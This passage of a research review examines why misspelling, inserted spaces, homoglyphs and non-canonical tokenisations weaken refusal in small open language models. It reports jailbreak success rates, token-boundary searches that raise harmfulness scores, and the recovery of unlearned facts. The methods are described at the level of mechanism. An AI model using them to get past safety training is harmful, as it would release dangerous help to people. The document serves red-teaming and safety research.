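The space did not work on two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5. But adding the digit 1 instead raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 28 per cent on Claude and from 19 to 58 per cent on GPT-3.5. This fits the explanation, since numbered lists begin with a 1.

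Lin and colleagues also trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. For one copy, they added a space token at the front of the examples. With a space at the end of the template, that copy gave harmful answers to 23 per cent of requests, compared with 99 per cent for the other. The copy trained with spaces remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks. The result supports the general idea that refusal is weak on token sequences that later training did not cover. It also shows that refusal can fail even when no safety words are split, so failures on unusual input do not necessarily support the narrower argument about split words.

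### Why black-box results have several explanations

A typo changes both the text and the tokens, so a harmful answer to a misspelled request does not show which change weakened refusal. Chance also affects the results when there are many attempts, and the model sometimes fails to interpret the request.

Maddula (2026) measured this loss of meaning in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*. Maddula sent 300 harmful requests to five small open models, in plain spelling and in six altered forms, and sorted the answers into harmful, safe, misunderstood and unclear. In leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, harmful answers fell from 22.9 to 2.4 per cent, while misunderstandings rose from 0.3 to 36.5 per cent. One model read "573p-by-573p", a leetspeak spelling of "step-by-step", as an image size of 573 by 573 pixels.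 A test that counted only harmful answers would have recorded a large improvement in safety.

The leetspeak also rarely got past a refusal. With plain spelling, the five models had given no harmful answer in 1,157 of 1,500 cases. Only 10 of those cases produced a harmful answer in leetspeak, and 46 did with homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look almost identical to the originals. Maddula tried each prompt only once and added emojis to both forms, so these counts partly reflect chance and the emojis. Still, they suggest that a single heavy alteration can confuse small models more often than it gets harmful answers from them.

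A high refusal rate can also be misleading. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects to four small open models. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. With homoglyphs, it refused 99 per cent of both, although a separate check showed that it could read most of the altered text. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 per cent of the harmful homoglyph requests but only 30 per cent of the harmless ones. The two models refused harmful homoglyph requests at about the same rate, but only Qwen still distinguished them from harmless ones.

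The wording around an altered request can also affect the result. Zhang and colleagues placed homoglyph text inside instructions that announced an encoding and asked the model to work with it. When they put plain text inside the same instructions, they found that the instructions caused most of the lost discrimination on two of the four models, while the changed characters did on a third. On the fourth, Mistral-7B, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

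## Experiments that change the tokens but not the text

Non-canonical tokenisations let researchers test whether the tokens matter when the text stays the same. If a model refuses a request in its canonical tokens but answers it in other tokens, the text can't explain the difference. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) uses this reasoning to isolate the effect of tokenisation on ordinary tasks, and other researchers have applied it to refusal. A model might also fail to recognise a familiar word in unfamiliar pieces, so researchers need to measure comprehension as well as refusal.

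### Distance from the canonical tokenisation

Geh and colleagues measured how far a tokenisation is from the canonical one by counting the new tokens that must be inserted to turn the canonical sequence into it. Deleting old tokens does not add to the distance, which makes it practical to draw random tokenisations at a fixed distance. The five-merge toy tokeniser described earlier allows ten tokenisations of "garden".

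| Distance | Tokenisations |
|---|---|
| 0 | [garden] |
| 2 | [gar, den] |
| 3 | [g, ar, den], [gar, d, en] |
| 4 | [g, a, r, den], [g, ar, d, en], [gar, d, e, n] |
| 5 | [g, a, r, d, en], [g, ar, d, e, n] |
| 6 | [g, a, r, d, e, n] |

More tokenisations lie at middle distances from the canonical one than at either extreme. In real text, the number peaks at a distance of about half the text's length, so a random draw from all tokenisations would rarely produce one close to the canonical. The team therefore represented tokenisations as paths through a graph, in which each token is a step from one position in the text to a later one. By tracking how many new tokens each path used, they could sample evenly from the tokenisations at any chosen distance.

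They first tested understanding with 15 multiple-choice questions, ranging from the capital of France to the number of bridges in London. At each distance from the canonical tokenisation, they sampled 128 tokenisations and checked whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the three wrong ones. The models were versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 with 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell gradually with distance, so nearby tokenisations kept most of the meaning. The test had enough questions to show this trend but too few to measure it precisely.

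### Random tokenisations of a harmful request

The team then repeated the procedure with a request for malware. They sampled 16 tokenisations at each distance and generated 32 answers to each, or 512 answers per distance. StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 to 1.

The canonical tokens tended to get the lowest scores, and random tokenisations far enough from them produced harmful answers without any search. Llama 3's scores rose with distance and then fell, as expected from the training-gap argument. OLMo 2's scores seemed to keep rising, perhaps because it could still interpret the text.

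However, this result comes from a single request. It shows that moving token boundaries at random can be enough to get a harmful answer, but not how often that would work on other requests.

### Searching for tokenisations that weaken refusal

For a larger test, Geh and colleagues replaced random sampling with a targeted search. The search makes small changes to the token boundaries and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer cooperatively. They ran it on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and MasterKey (45). The table shows mean StrongREJECT scores, with 32 answers per request.

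| Model | Tokens | AdvBench | Malicious | MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | canonical | 0.023 | 0.176 | 0.272 |
| Llama 3 | searched | 0.275 | 0.517 | 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | canonical | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.219 |
| Gemma 2 | searched | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | canonical | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.231 |
| OLMo 2 | searched | 0.214 | 0.238 | 0.370 |

The scores rose for every model on every set, although the text of the requests never changed. On AdvBench they rose by a factor of 7 to 14, from very low starting values. GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the answers, gave its highest harm rating to 24 per cent of Llama 3's answers on AdvBench, up from 1 per cent with canonical tokens. For Gemma 2 the figure rose from 0.6 to 6 per cent, and for OLMo 2 from 0.3 to 11 per cent. Even after a search, most answers did not get the highest rating.

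The team compared the search with three attacks that add text to a request. On Llama 3, the tokenizations it found scored higher than all three attacks. On AdvBench, though, the best text attack scored well above them on the other two models, reaching 0.429 on Gemma 2 and 0.447 on OLMo 2. Token boundaries are therefore one of several weaknesses, and not the largest in those two models. The same tokenizations also increased the number of harmful requests that got past separate safety classifiers. In another experiment, a similar search made models more likely to obey a hostile instruction attached to a harmless request.

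The search is good evidence that refusal depends on token boundaries, but weak evidence about ordinary fragmentation. It looks for the worst case among many tokenisations, and the ones it finds may work for reasons that have little to do with split words. A person who makes a typo does not choose how the text is tokenised. The random samples are closer to that situation, but they cover only one request.

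Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that on harmless tasks, too, models that perform well on random tokenisations can still lose accuracy on searched ones. They trained models on randomly split text, using several ways of choosing the splits. One method favoured some splits over others and could not produce certain tokenisations at all. Models trained with it performed well on random tokenisations but lost much more accuracy on searched ones than models trained on evenly sampled splits did.

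### How well models understand unusual tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested understanding on a much larger scale, using the 20 benchmarks mentioned earlier, which cover subjects such as science, mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows what percentage of its normal performance each of their three chat models kept, on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
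| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The models that did best with canonical tokens also kept the largest share of their performance. Finer splits generally reduced performance more. All three models kept more of their performance when they wrote out an answer than when they only picked an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writes its answer in canonical tokens, so it soon has some normally tokenized text to work from.

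Non-canonical tokens even helped with a few tasks, although the model was trained on canonical ones. Llama-3.1-8B's tokeniser, like GPT-4o's, groups digits in threes from the left. When the researchers grouped them from the right instead, as people do with commas, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. Splitting code into single characters raised accuracy at describing what the code does from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent.

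In Zheng and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 lost far more performance than Llama 3.1, which raises doubt about one of Geh and colleagues' explanations. Geh and colleagues suggested that OLMo 2's harmfulness scores kept rising because it retained the meaning of fragmented text better than Llama 3. The two results may still be compatible, because Geh and colleagues tested understanding with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, much smaller than the one Zheng and colleagues used.

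### Differences between languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests in English. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi reported tests of three chat models in 27 languages on six tasks, including reading comprehension, school science and mathematics. When the text was split into tokens at random, performance fell by an average of 23.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. When it was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 per cent, in the same order.

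English was comparatively stable. Languages that the tokeniser already breaks into many tokens per word tended to lose more, even though a model has more practice with small pieces in those languages. These languages often make up less of the training data, and Ghosh and Jyothi could not separate the effect of this from the effect of the splitting. They excluded nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, from the main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves few other tokenisations to test.

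The researchers repeated one task using only tokenisations within 5 per cent of the canonical length, to check whether the extra length of fragmented text caused the losses. Most of the loss remained in most languages, so the position of token boundaries matters as well as their number. This supports the idea that models depend on particular familiar tokens.

The study measured accuracy, not refusal. A model that understands fragmented Hungarian poorly might refuse less often, but its harmful answers might also be less useful. The training-gap argument therefore doesn't lead to a simple prediction about which languages are most at risk. Ghosh and Jyothi also note that the attack by Geh and colleagues had been demonstrated only in English.

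### Why answering might survive better than refusing

These experiments bring back the hardest premise of the training-gap argument, that answering carries over to unusual tokens better than refusing does.

Geh and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues before them, attribute the difference to the scale of pretraining. They suggest that a model learns the meaning of many tokenisations of a text during pretraining, while safety training may affect mainly the canonical one. Misspellings are a likely source of this knowledge. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier finding that broken tokens hardly affected the Llama model's output, probably because its training data already contained such tokens in misspelled words. Safety data may contain few such tokens. Li and colleagues found no deliberately fragmented prompts among 30,000 examples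 from public alignment datasets.

Pretraining alone does not teach a model to answer fragmented questions. Zheng and colleagues tested two families of models after each stage of training, with every question split into single characters. The pretrained models wrote near-nonsense, such as "haviin gauests", though it was sometimes on the right subject. The models wrote coherent answers after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and later stages improved them much less.

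To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers trained a small Llama model on one set of instructions in several formats and measured what share of the words in its answers were among the 10,000 most common in English. The share was 79 per cent with the normal chat format and 7 per cent without the markers between question and answer. "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked well. When the researchers split ordinary passages in two and presented the halves as a question and an answer, the share was 18 per cent, so the model needed real instructions as well as a clear boundary before its reply.

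The model could already read the fragments before fine-tuning. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words split into characters, the pretrained version succeeded 91 per cent of the time and the chat version 92 per cent. They then gave each version a misspelled word and a correct word split into characters, and asked which was misspelled. The pretrained version scored 48 per cent and the chat version 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Both seemed to recognise the split word but treat it as misspelled, so changing only the tokens does not completely separate the effects of tokenisation from those of spelling. The pretrained version probably continued the apparent misspelling in its own text, while the chat version had learned to write fluently whatever the question looked like.

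These results suggest why unusual tokens might disrupt answering less than refusal. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write a clear reply after the marker in nearly every training example, whatever the request, but to refuse only when the content is harmful. If unusual tokens weaken the signs of harm, the model may answer, as it does with most requests. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

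The gap between how well models keep answering and how well they keep refusing may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests in canonical tokens. If it kept 87.7 per cent of those refusals with random tokens, the same share that Llama-3.1-8B kept of its benchmark performance, it would refuse 86. Its failures to refuse would rise sevenfold, from 2 to 14, even though refusals and accuracy had fallen by the same proportion. Comparing harmful answers found by a search with accuracy on random tokenisations is also unfair, because a search for wrong answers would lower accuracy further. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same kind of tokenisation for both. Geh and colleagues did this with their random samples, but only with 15 questions and one harmful request.

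Some harmless skills also fail to carry over to other tokenisations. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, using canonical tokens. Random tokenisations then reduced its accuracy by 29.8 per cent. When they fine-tuned the same model on varied tokenisations, its accuracy stayed nearly constant as they added more splits, and it did no worse on canonical tokens. For this task at least, the problem was that the original fine-tuning data lacked varied tokenisations.

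Training on varied tokenisations helped much less in a similar experiment by Ghosh and Jyothi, who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions and tested it in all 27 languages. Their best mixture of tokenisations raised accuracy on random tokens from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent. But accuracy on canonical tokens also rose, from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6 per cent and the model was no less sensitive to tokenisation. This training may work unusually well for questions about letters, because they depend directly on how the tokeniser divides a word.

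### Recovering edited and unlearned facts

If changes made after pretraining tend to be tied to canonical tokens, the same weakness should appear in changes unrelated to refusal. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found it in both model editing and unlearning. Model editing adjusts some of a model's internal numbers so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Unlearning is meant to remove a fact altogether. Developers use both to correct outdated information or delete personal data without retraining the whole model.

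In their September 2026 paper, the researchers applied six editing and unlearning techniques to five open models, using facts from six datasets. They then gave each model the same prompt in 30 random non-canonical tokenisations. On average, 38.6 per cent of these brought back the old answer, with rates from about 20 to 59 per cent depending on the model, technique and dataset.

Before the researchers edited facts about real authors in a Llama 3 model, 70.1 per cent of the alternative tokenisations produced the original answer. Afterwards, 43.8 per cent still did, about 30 per cent produced the new answer, and 26.5 per cent produced neither. The edit had some effect on tokens it had not involved, but much less than on the canonical ones.

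As with refusal, a guided search worked better than random sampling. Baser and colleagues selected tokenisations whose internal activity was moderately similar to that of the canonical prompt. Tokenisations that are too similar tend to trigger the edit, and those that are too different lose the fact. Among responses that avoided the new answer, the most common was the original fact in 60.9 per cent of cases with guidance and 30.7 per cent with random sampling.

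These results broadly fit the training-gap argument, but they probably exaggerate the problem for safety training. The editing techniques change a small part of the model, located with the canonical prompt, whereas safety training usually adjusts far more of the model, using many different requests. Baser and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning suppressed the old answers more reliably across tokenisations, although its side effects on other knowledge were 5.2 times as large. When they added the successful tokenisations to later edits, fewer alternative tokenisations worked, but this also disturbed neighbouring facts.

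### Who can choose the tokens

An ordinary user of a chat service cannot carry out any of these attacks, because the service always gives typed text its canonical tokenisation, a limit Geh and colleagues acknowledge. Their search also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies do not reveal. A service that accepts tokens directly can restore the canonical tokenisation by converting them back to text and tokenising it again.

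Text-only access restricts other attacks too. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents tools for testing models, explains that a search over tokens can find sequences that no typed text would produce. Many earlier tools filtered these sequences by checking the attacker's text on its own, which missed cases where its first or last characters would merge with neighbouring text. In some runs, up to 15 per cent of the sequences that passed the filter could not be produced by typing. An attack that works in a laboratory may therefore be impossible on a public service, even when the researchers have tried to filter out such sequences.

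The direct risk is to open models, but anyone who runs one can also modify it, so retokenising is only one of several ways around its safety training. All the models tested were open and fairly small, with no more than 14 billion parameters where the studies give a size. The results therefore don't show how the strongest commercial models would respond to unusual tokens.

For public services, these experiments matter mainly as evidence about why altered spelling gets past safety training. Typing a space inside a word is the closest a user can come to reproducing them.

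## Experiments that split chosen words

In their July 2026 experiments, Li and colleagues mainly split words by typing spaces inside them. They tested five open chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests from HarmBench. They also tried altering only chosen words in a request.

### Measuring refusal at the first word

Generating and judging thousands of answers is slow, so the team mostly measured the logit gap, which needs only the model's scores for the first word of its answer:

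gap = max z(r) − max z(a)

Here z is a word's score. The r words often begin refusals ("I", "Sorry", "As", "No", "Unfortunately" and "cannot"), and the a words often begin compliance ("Sure", "Okay", "Here" and "Step"). The example below uses invented scores and omits most of the listed words.

| First word | Normal spelling | One word split |
|---|---|---|
| I | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Sorry | 15.5 | 11.0 |
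| Sure | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Here | 9.5 | 14.0 |

With normal spelling, the logit for "I" is 17.0 − 11.0 = 6.0 higher than the logit for "Sure", so softmax makes "I" about 400 times as probable (e^6). After the split, the logit for "I" is 12.5 and the logit for "Here" is 14.0, so "Here" is about 4.5 times as probable as "I" (e^1.5).

The measure comes from *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025). Li and colleagues cite that paper as independent validation, but Li and Liu also wrote the newer paper. On 520 harmful requests with normal spelling, three small chat models began 92 to 99 per cent of their answers with a token from Li and Liu's refusal list, so a refusal usually does start at the first word.

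*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly different measure, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the usual refusal openings. This earlier measure compares refusal with every other way of starting an answer, whereas the logit gap compares it with only four words. Some answers begin with a word on neither list, such as a reply from Qwen-3-4B, printed by Li and colleagues, that begins "It seems there may be a misunderstanding".

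The word "I" is also ambiguous. Arditi and colleagues disabled a model's refusals and then asked it for proof that the Earth is flat. The reply opened with "I'm happy to help!" and explained that the Earth is round, which is harmless content even though the first word is on the refusal list.

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) compared each successful jailbreak with the model's refusal of the original request to measure how often the first word fails to distinguish the two answers. The first words matched in 10.0 per cent of 1,018 cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 5.5 per cent of 1,504 on Gemma-2-2B. These matches were concentrated in a few types of attack.

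Li and colleagues checked the gap against real behaviour by giving four models 100 normally spelled HarmBench requests each. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one. The AUC is 0.5 for a measure that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Model | Refused | Answered | AUC |
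|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 74 | 26 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79 | 21 | 0.66 |
| All four | 293 | 107 | 0.84 |

The models refused none of the requests with a negative gap and 94 per cent of those with a gap above 20. The gap predicts refusal well for Llama but poorly for Qwen-2.5-7B. The pooled AUC probably also reflects differences between the models. Llama has larger gaps than Mistral on average and refuses more often, which raises the pooled AUC even if the gap is a weak predictor of which requests either model refuses.

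A positive gap does not guarantee a refusal. Mistral's gap was positive for all 50 requests on one list, yet the model answered almost half of the 100 requests in the behaviour check.

### Inserted spaces

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues took 50 HarmBench requests and kept those with a positive gap. A search then added spaces to each request where they lowered the gap, within limits meant to preserve the meaning. The search stopped when the gap turned negative or after 20 spaces. For four of the models, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers.

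| Model | Positive gap at first | Turned negative | Harmful | Partly harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 10 | 12 | 17 |

(The judged answers include 41 of Qwen-3-4B's 42.)

The spaces made the gap negative on 80 to 100 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. But only 80 of the 167 judged answers (48 per cent) were at least partly harmful, and 30 (18 per cent) were fully harmful. Li and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a first trigger in a safety system with several layers, and reject the stronger claim that a negative gap leads to harm.

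Even the 48 per cent is uncertain, because the judge was given only the first 300 characters of each answer. It could miss harmful details that came later, or count an answer as harmful because of its opening when nothing harmful followed. Its "not harmful" category also combined refusals with vague answers and answers to a different question, so the figures don't show how often a model understood the request and refused, and how often it misunderstood.

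The results also don't show how many of these answers the spaces caused. Mistral answered 48 of 100 correctly spelled requests in the behaviour check, so it would probably have given some of its 30 harmful answers without any spaces. The evidence is stronger for Llama, which answered only 12 of 100 requests with normal spelling but gave answers that were at least partly harmful in 22 of the 39 cases where spaces had turned its gap negative.

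The search was designed to find spaces that lower the gap, so the high rates prove that such spaces exist but do not prove that they work because they split words. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other experiments for evidence of the cause. A useful control would be to run the same search with spaces allowed only between words, or only inside harmless words.

Random changes are a fairer test of ordinary misspelling. The team made 20 random versions of each request for several kinds of change and recorded how often the gap turned negative on Qwen-3-4B. In a separate test on 200 requests, they counted harmful answers under a strict standard.

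| Random change | Gap turned negative (% of requests) | Harmful answers (% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 88 | 0.5 |
| Digits for letters | 65 | 2.5 |
| Odd capitals | 41 | 2.5 |
| Inserted spaces | 29 | 0.5 |

Random spaces turned the gap negative on 29 per cent of requests, compared with 86 per cent for the search. Li and colleagues suggest that random spaces often fall where a token boundary already exists, while scrambling reliably breaks up the important words. The ranking in the middle column fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that scrambled text is the hardest to read.

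The harmful answers are a better reason for caution. The figures in the last column each represent one to five requests, too few to rank the kinds of change, but all are far smaller than the share of negative gaps. Scrambling seemed to remove the tendency to refuse on almost nine requests in ten, yet it produced a harmful answer on one request in 200. The tests differed, so the columns are not directly comparable, but on this model a negative gap was clearly a poor predictor of harm once the text had changed. The AUC figures don't show this problem because they come from requests with normal spelling.

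### Single letters and added symbols

Whether an unfamiliar token weakens refusal seems to depend on where the change falls. For the 520,000 single-letter substitutions described earlier, the team tried almost every lowercase letter at every position in up to 50 requests per model. Only 13 per cent of the substitutions moved the gap by more than 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, 15 per cent on Mistral-7B, 19 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 per cent on Qwen-3-4B.

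Li and colleagues then asked Gemini to label the safety words without showing it any gap measurements. The sensitive positions tended to fall in those words, and at least 75 per cent of the positions that Gemini labelled neutral had almost no effect. Sensitivity to single letters was also a moderate predictor of which requests would get past safety training when altered at random over many attempts (a rank correlation of 0.45).

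This is good evidence against the idea that any change of tokens is enough. But the effect was less concentrated than the low percentages suggest. The share of positions with at least one substitution that moved the gap by more than 1 ranged from 35 per cent (Llama) to 63 per cent (Qwen-3-4B). The threshold includes movements in either direction, so some of those substitutions made refusal more likely.

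Substituting letters cannot separate the effect of fragmentation from that of a change in meaning. Replacing one letter turns "garden" into "warden" or "harden", which are different words and may well be single tokens too. If such a change lowers the gap in a harmful request, it probably does so by changing what the request means. Comparing substitutions that break a word into many tokens with those that leave it as one would help to separate the two effects.

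The next control used Unicode characters that add tokens beside the safety words without splitting them. Li and colleagues had said in advance that it would count against their account if these characters lowered the gap as much as splitting the words did. They tested eight kinds on Qwen-3-4B. On average, these characters changed the gap by 0.48, while an inserted space changed it by 1.07, or 2.2 times as much.

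The training-gap argument predicts this direction, but the test covers only one model, and both effects are small compared with the average gaps of 9 or more on normally spelled requests. The symbols had almost half the effect of the spaces without breaking any safety word. Something other than fragmentation, such as the general strangeness of the text, might therefore explain part of the spaces' effect too.

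### Safety words and neutral words

The most informative experiment altered exactly one word in each attempt, either a safety word or a neutral one, depending on the condition. Li and colleagues tried each of 200 HarmBench requests up to 200 times and added a sixth model, Qwen-2.5-72B. The middle columns show the percentage of requests that got an answer without a refusal phrase in at least one attempt.

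| Model | Safety word altered | Neutral word altered | Which condition the judge found more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.1 | 65.5 | safety word |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3 | 58.1 | no difference |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.0 | 25.0 | safety word |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 13.3 | safety word |
| Qwen-3-4B | 34.1 | 16.1 | safety word |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.4 | 12.1 | neutral word, slightly |

Altering a safety word got past refusal more often on all six models, by 16 to 28 percentage points. The difference appeared with just one attempt (5.0 against 1.1 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B) and mostly grew with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues could not find this pattern when they altered whole requests at random.

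However, the middle columns count any answer without a refusal phrase, including a confused one. When Gemini judged whether the answers were harmful, altering safety words produced more harmful answers than altering neutral words on only four of the six models. The two conditions tied on Mistral, and altering neutral words produced slightly more on Qwen-2.5-72B. At least on those two models, the extra non-refusals seem to have been mostly useless to an attacker.

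Besides differing from neutral words in their effect on refusal, safety words usually carry the subject of the request. In "Tell me how to water the garden", a reader who cannot make out "tell" still knows what the question is about, but one who cannot make out "garden" does not. A model that cannot recognize the dangerous word may fail to refuse because the rest of the request appears harmless. That would produce this pattern of many missing refusals but fewer harmful answers.

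Altering safety words led four models to give more answers that provided harmful help with the original request. Such an answer shows that the model worked out what the user wanted, so lost content can't be the whole explanation. For those models the result supports the training-gap argument, although they may have needed only a rough idea of the subject. A cleaner experiment would change only the tokens of the safety words and keep their spelling, as Geh and colleagues did for whole requests. Another would alter harmless words that are equally important to the meaning.

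Altering neutral words alone also got an answer without a refusal phrase on 12 to 66 per cent of requests after 200 attempts. Random token sampling is unlikely to explain this, because the team ran these attacks at temperature 0. On Gemma and Mistral, altering neutral words worked more than three quarters as often as altering safety words. Splitting the dangerous words therefore makes the attack more effective, but on some models most of the vulnerability doesn't depend on it.

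### Whether the models can read the fragments

The argument holds only if models understand the split words in the requests they fail to refuse. Li and colleagues tested this by splitting 20 safety words and asking each model to complete a sentence about what each word refers to. Qwen-2.5-7B identified 60 per cent of the words, Llama-3.1-8B 45 per cent, Mistral-7B 40 per cent, Qwen-3-4B 35 per cent and Gemma-3-4B 30 per cent.

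Li and colleagues call this substantial comprehension, but four of the five models failed on more than half of the words. With only 20 words, each is worth 5 percentage points, so the differences between models could easily be due to chance. The team did not report a score for the same words left whole or calculate how often a model would succeed by guessing. A model might also lose points by declining to explain a dangerous word that it had recognised.

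However, a word by itself is harder to recognise than one in a request, where the other words help. Llama-3.1-8B also repeated most split words correctly in Zheng and colleagues' tests, although repeating a word is easier than explaining it. The two results suggest that models can often read fragments, but that how well they do so varies greatly between tasks.

Models with lower scores also tended to give harmful answers less often in the space experiment. Gemma and Qwen-3-4B, which identified the fewest words, gave wholly or partly harmful answers in 39 and 29 per cent of the judged cases, compared with 56 and 65 per cent for Llama and Mistral. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but the pattern is consistent with poor comprehension limiting the harm.

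A model may recognise a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Kumar and Ahuja cite an earlier finding that in 90 per cent of successful jailbreaks, the model's internal activity correctly marked the request as harmful. Those attacks were not specifically about spelling, but they make it more plausible that a model can understand a harmful request with altered spelling and still fail to refuse it.

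### Refusal before safety training

A rival explanation is that the failure originates in pretraining. Fragments of a word are rarer than the whole word, so the model may learn only weak associations between them and the text that should follow. If so, splitting a word would weaken every response that depends on it, including refusal, and the clean spelling of the safety data would not be the real problem.

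Li and colleagues tried to rule this out with base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further as chat assistants. They measured the average logit gap on 50 harmful requests with normal spelling.

| Model | Base model, plain text | Base model, chat format | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.6 | −0.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.0 |

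Later training made the gap 3.5 to 9 times as large as in base models given plain text. Li and colleagues consider this the fairer comparison because base models have not learned the chat format. Li and Liu had found similar increases in smaller models. On 520 requests, the median gap rose from 0.8 to 12.7 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 2.4 to 14.8 in Gemma-2-2B. Li and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the refusal signal, so weak links from pretraining do not drive the failure.

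The measurements support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Safety training builds on what the model learned about each token in pretraining. It could link a whole word strongly to refusal, but that link could still fail on the word's fragments if the model had learned little about what they mean. A small gap in the base model doesn't rule this out. The experiment also split no words, so it did not measure how much splitting disturbs a base model. A more direct test would split the same words in both versions of the model and compare the loss of refusal with the loss of ordinary comprehension.

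Base models do refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models refused 48 per cent of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48, 35 and 16 per cent of requests from another list. Later training seems, at least in part, to have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse.

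Some of that tendency may come from chat transcripts in the pretraining data. Commenters on the 2024 post pointed out that Qwen2's developers deliberately included instruction examples in pretraining, so recent "base" models are not always trained on web text alone. But Kissane and colleagues also tested the first LLaMA model, whose training data predate ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the requests. Many of its refusals were short and blunt, and some were only a statement that it did not understand or could not do the task.

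These refusal rates also show that a small positive gap means little. Base Mistral's gap was positive on 49 of 50 requests in Li and colleagues' test, but Yu and colleagues found that a base version of Mistral refused only 16 per cent of the requests on their list. The lists differ, and the versions may too, but a difference this large probably arises because "I", "As" and "No" begin many ordinary sentences. A model trained mainly to continue text can therefore score them above "Sure" and "Okay" even when it is unlikely to refuse.

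## What happens inside the model

Altered spelling changes the tokens the model receives, but the early layers can often combine a word's fragments into something close to the normal word. If this happens before the layers that determine refusal, the altered spelling should make little difference to whether the model refuses. How much of the failure comes from the input therefore depends on how well the early layers recover the word and on which layers determine refusal.

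Researchers study what happens inside the model by reading and changing its activations, the vectors it computes at each position in the text. Each layer updates these vectors through self-attention and then through a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately.

### Rebuilding words from fragments

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of this repair, which later work calls word recovery. They took words that are normally single tokens, such as "cats", and split them into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. If the nearest row belonged to the original word, they counted the word as recovered. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the share of words recovered peaked at more than 80 per cent in layer 15, and 93 per cent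 of the words were recovered in at least one layer.

The researchers then repeated the test with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters or by deleting or adding one. At the best layer, the model recovered only about 40 per cent of these words. The artificial splits had kept every letter, so this large drop suggests that fragmentation is only part of the difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because the typos and the splits did not produce the same fragments.

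Models also use the words they rebuild. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two, and it answered 88 per cent correctly. When they deleted the feed-forward updates that matched the country's full name, accuracy fell to 41 per cent. Deleting the same number of random updates reduced accuracy only to 74 per cent.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (June 2026), Busigin and Pinter worked out how the pieces of a split word combine. They used activation patching, copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the result changes. They judged success by how similar the vector at the word's last piece was, near the end of the network, to the vector the model computes for the whole word.

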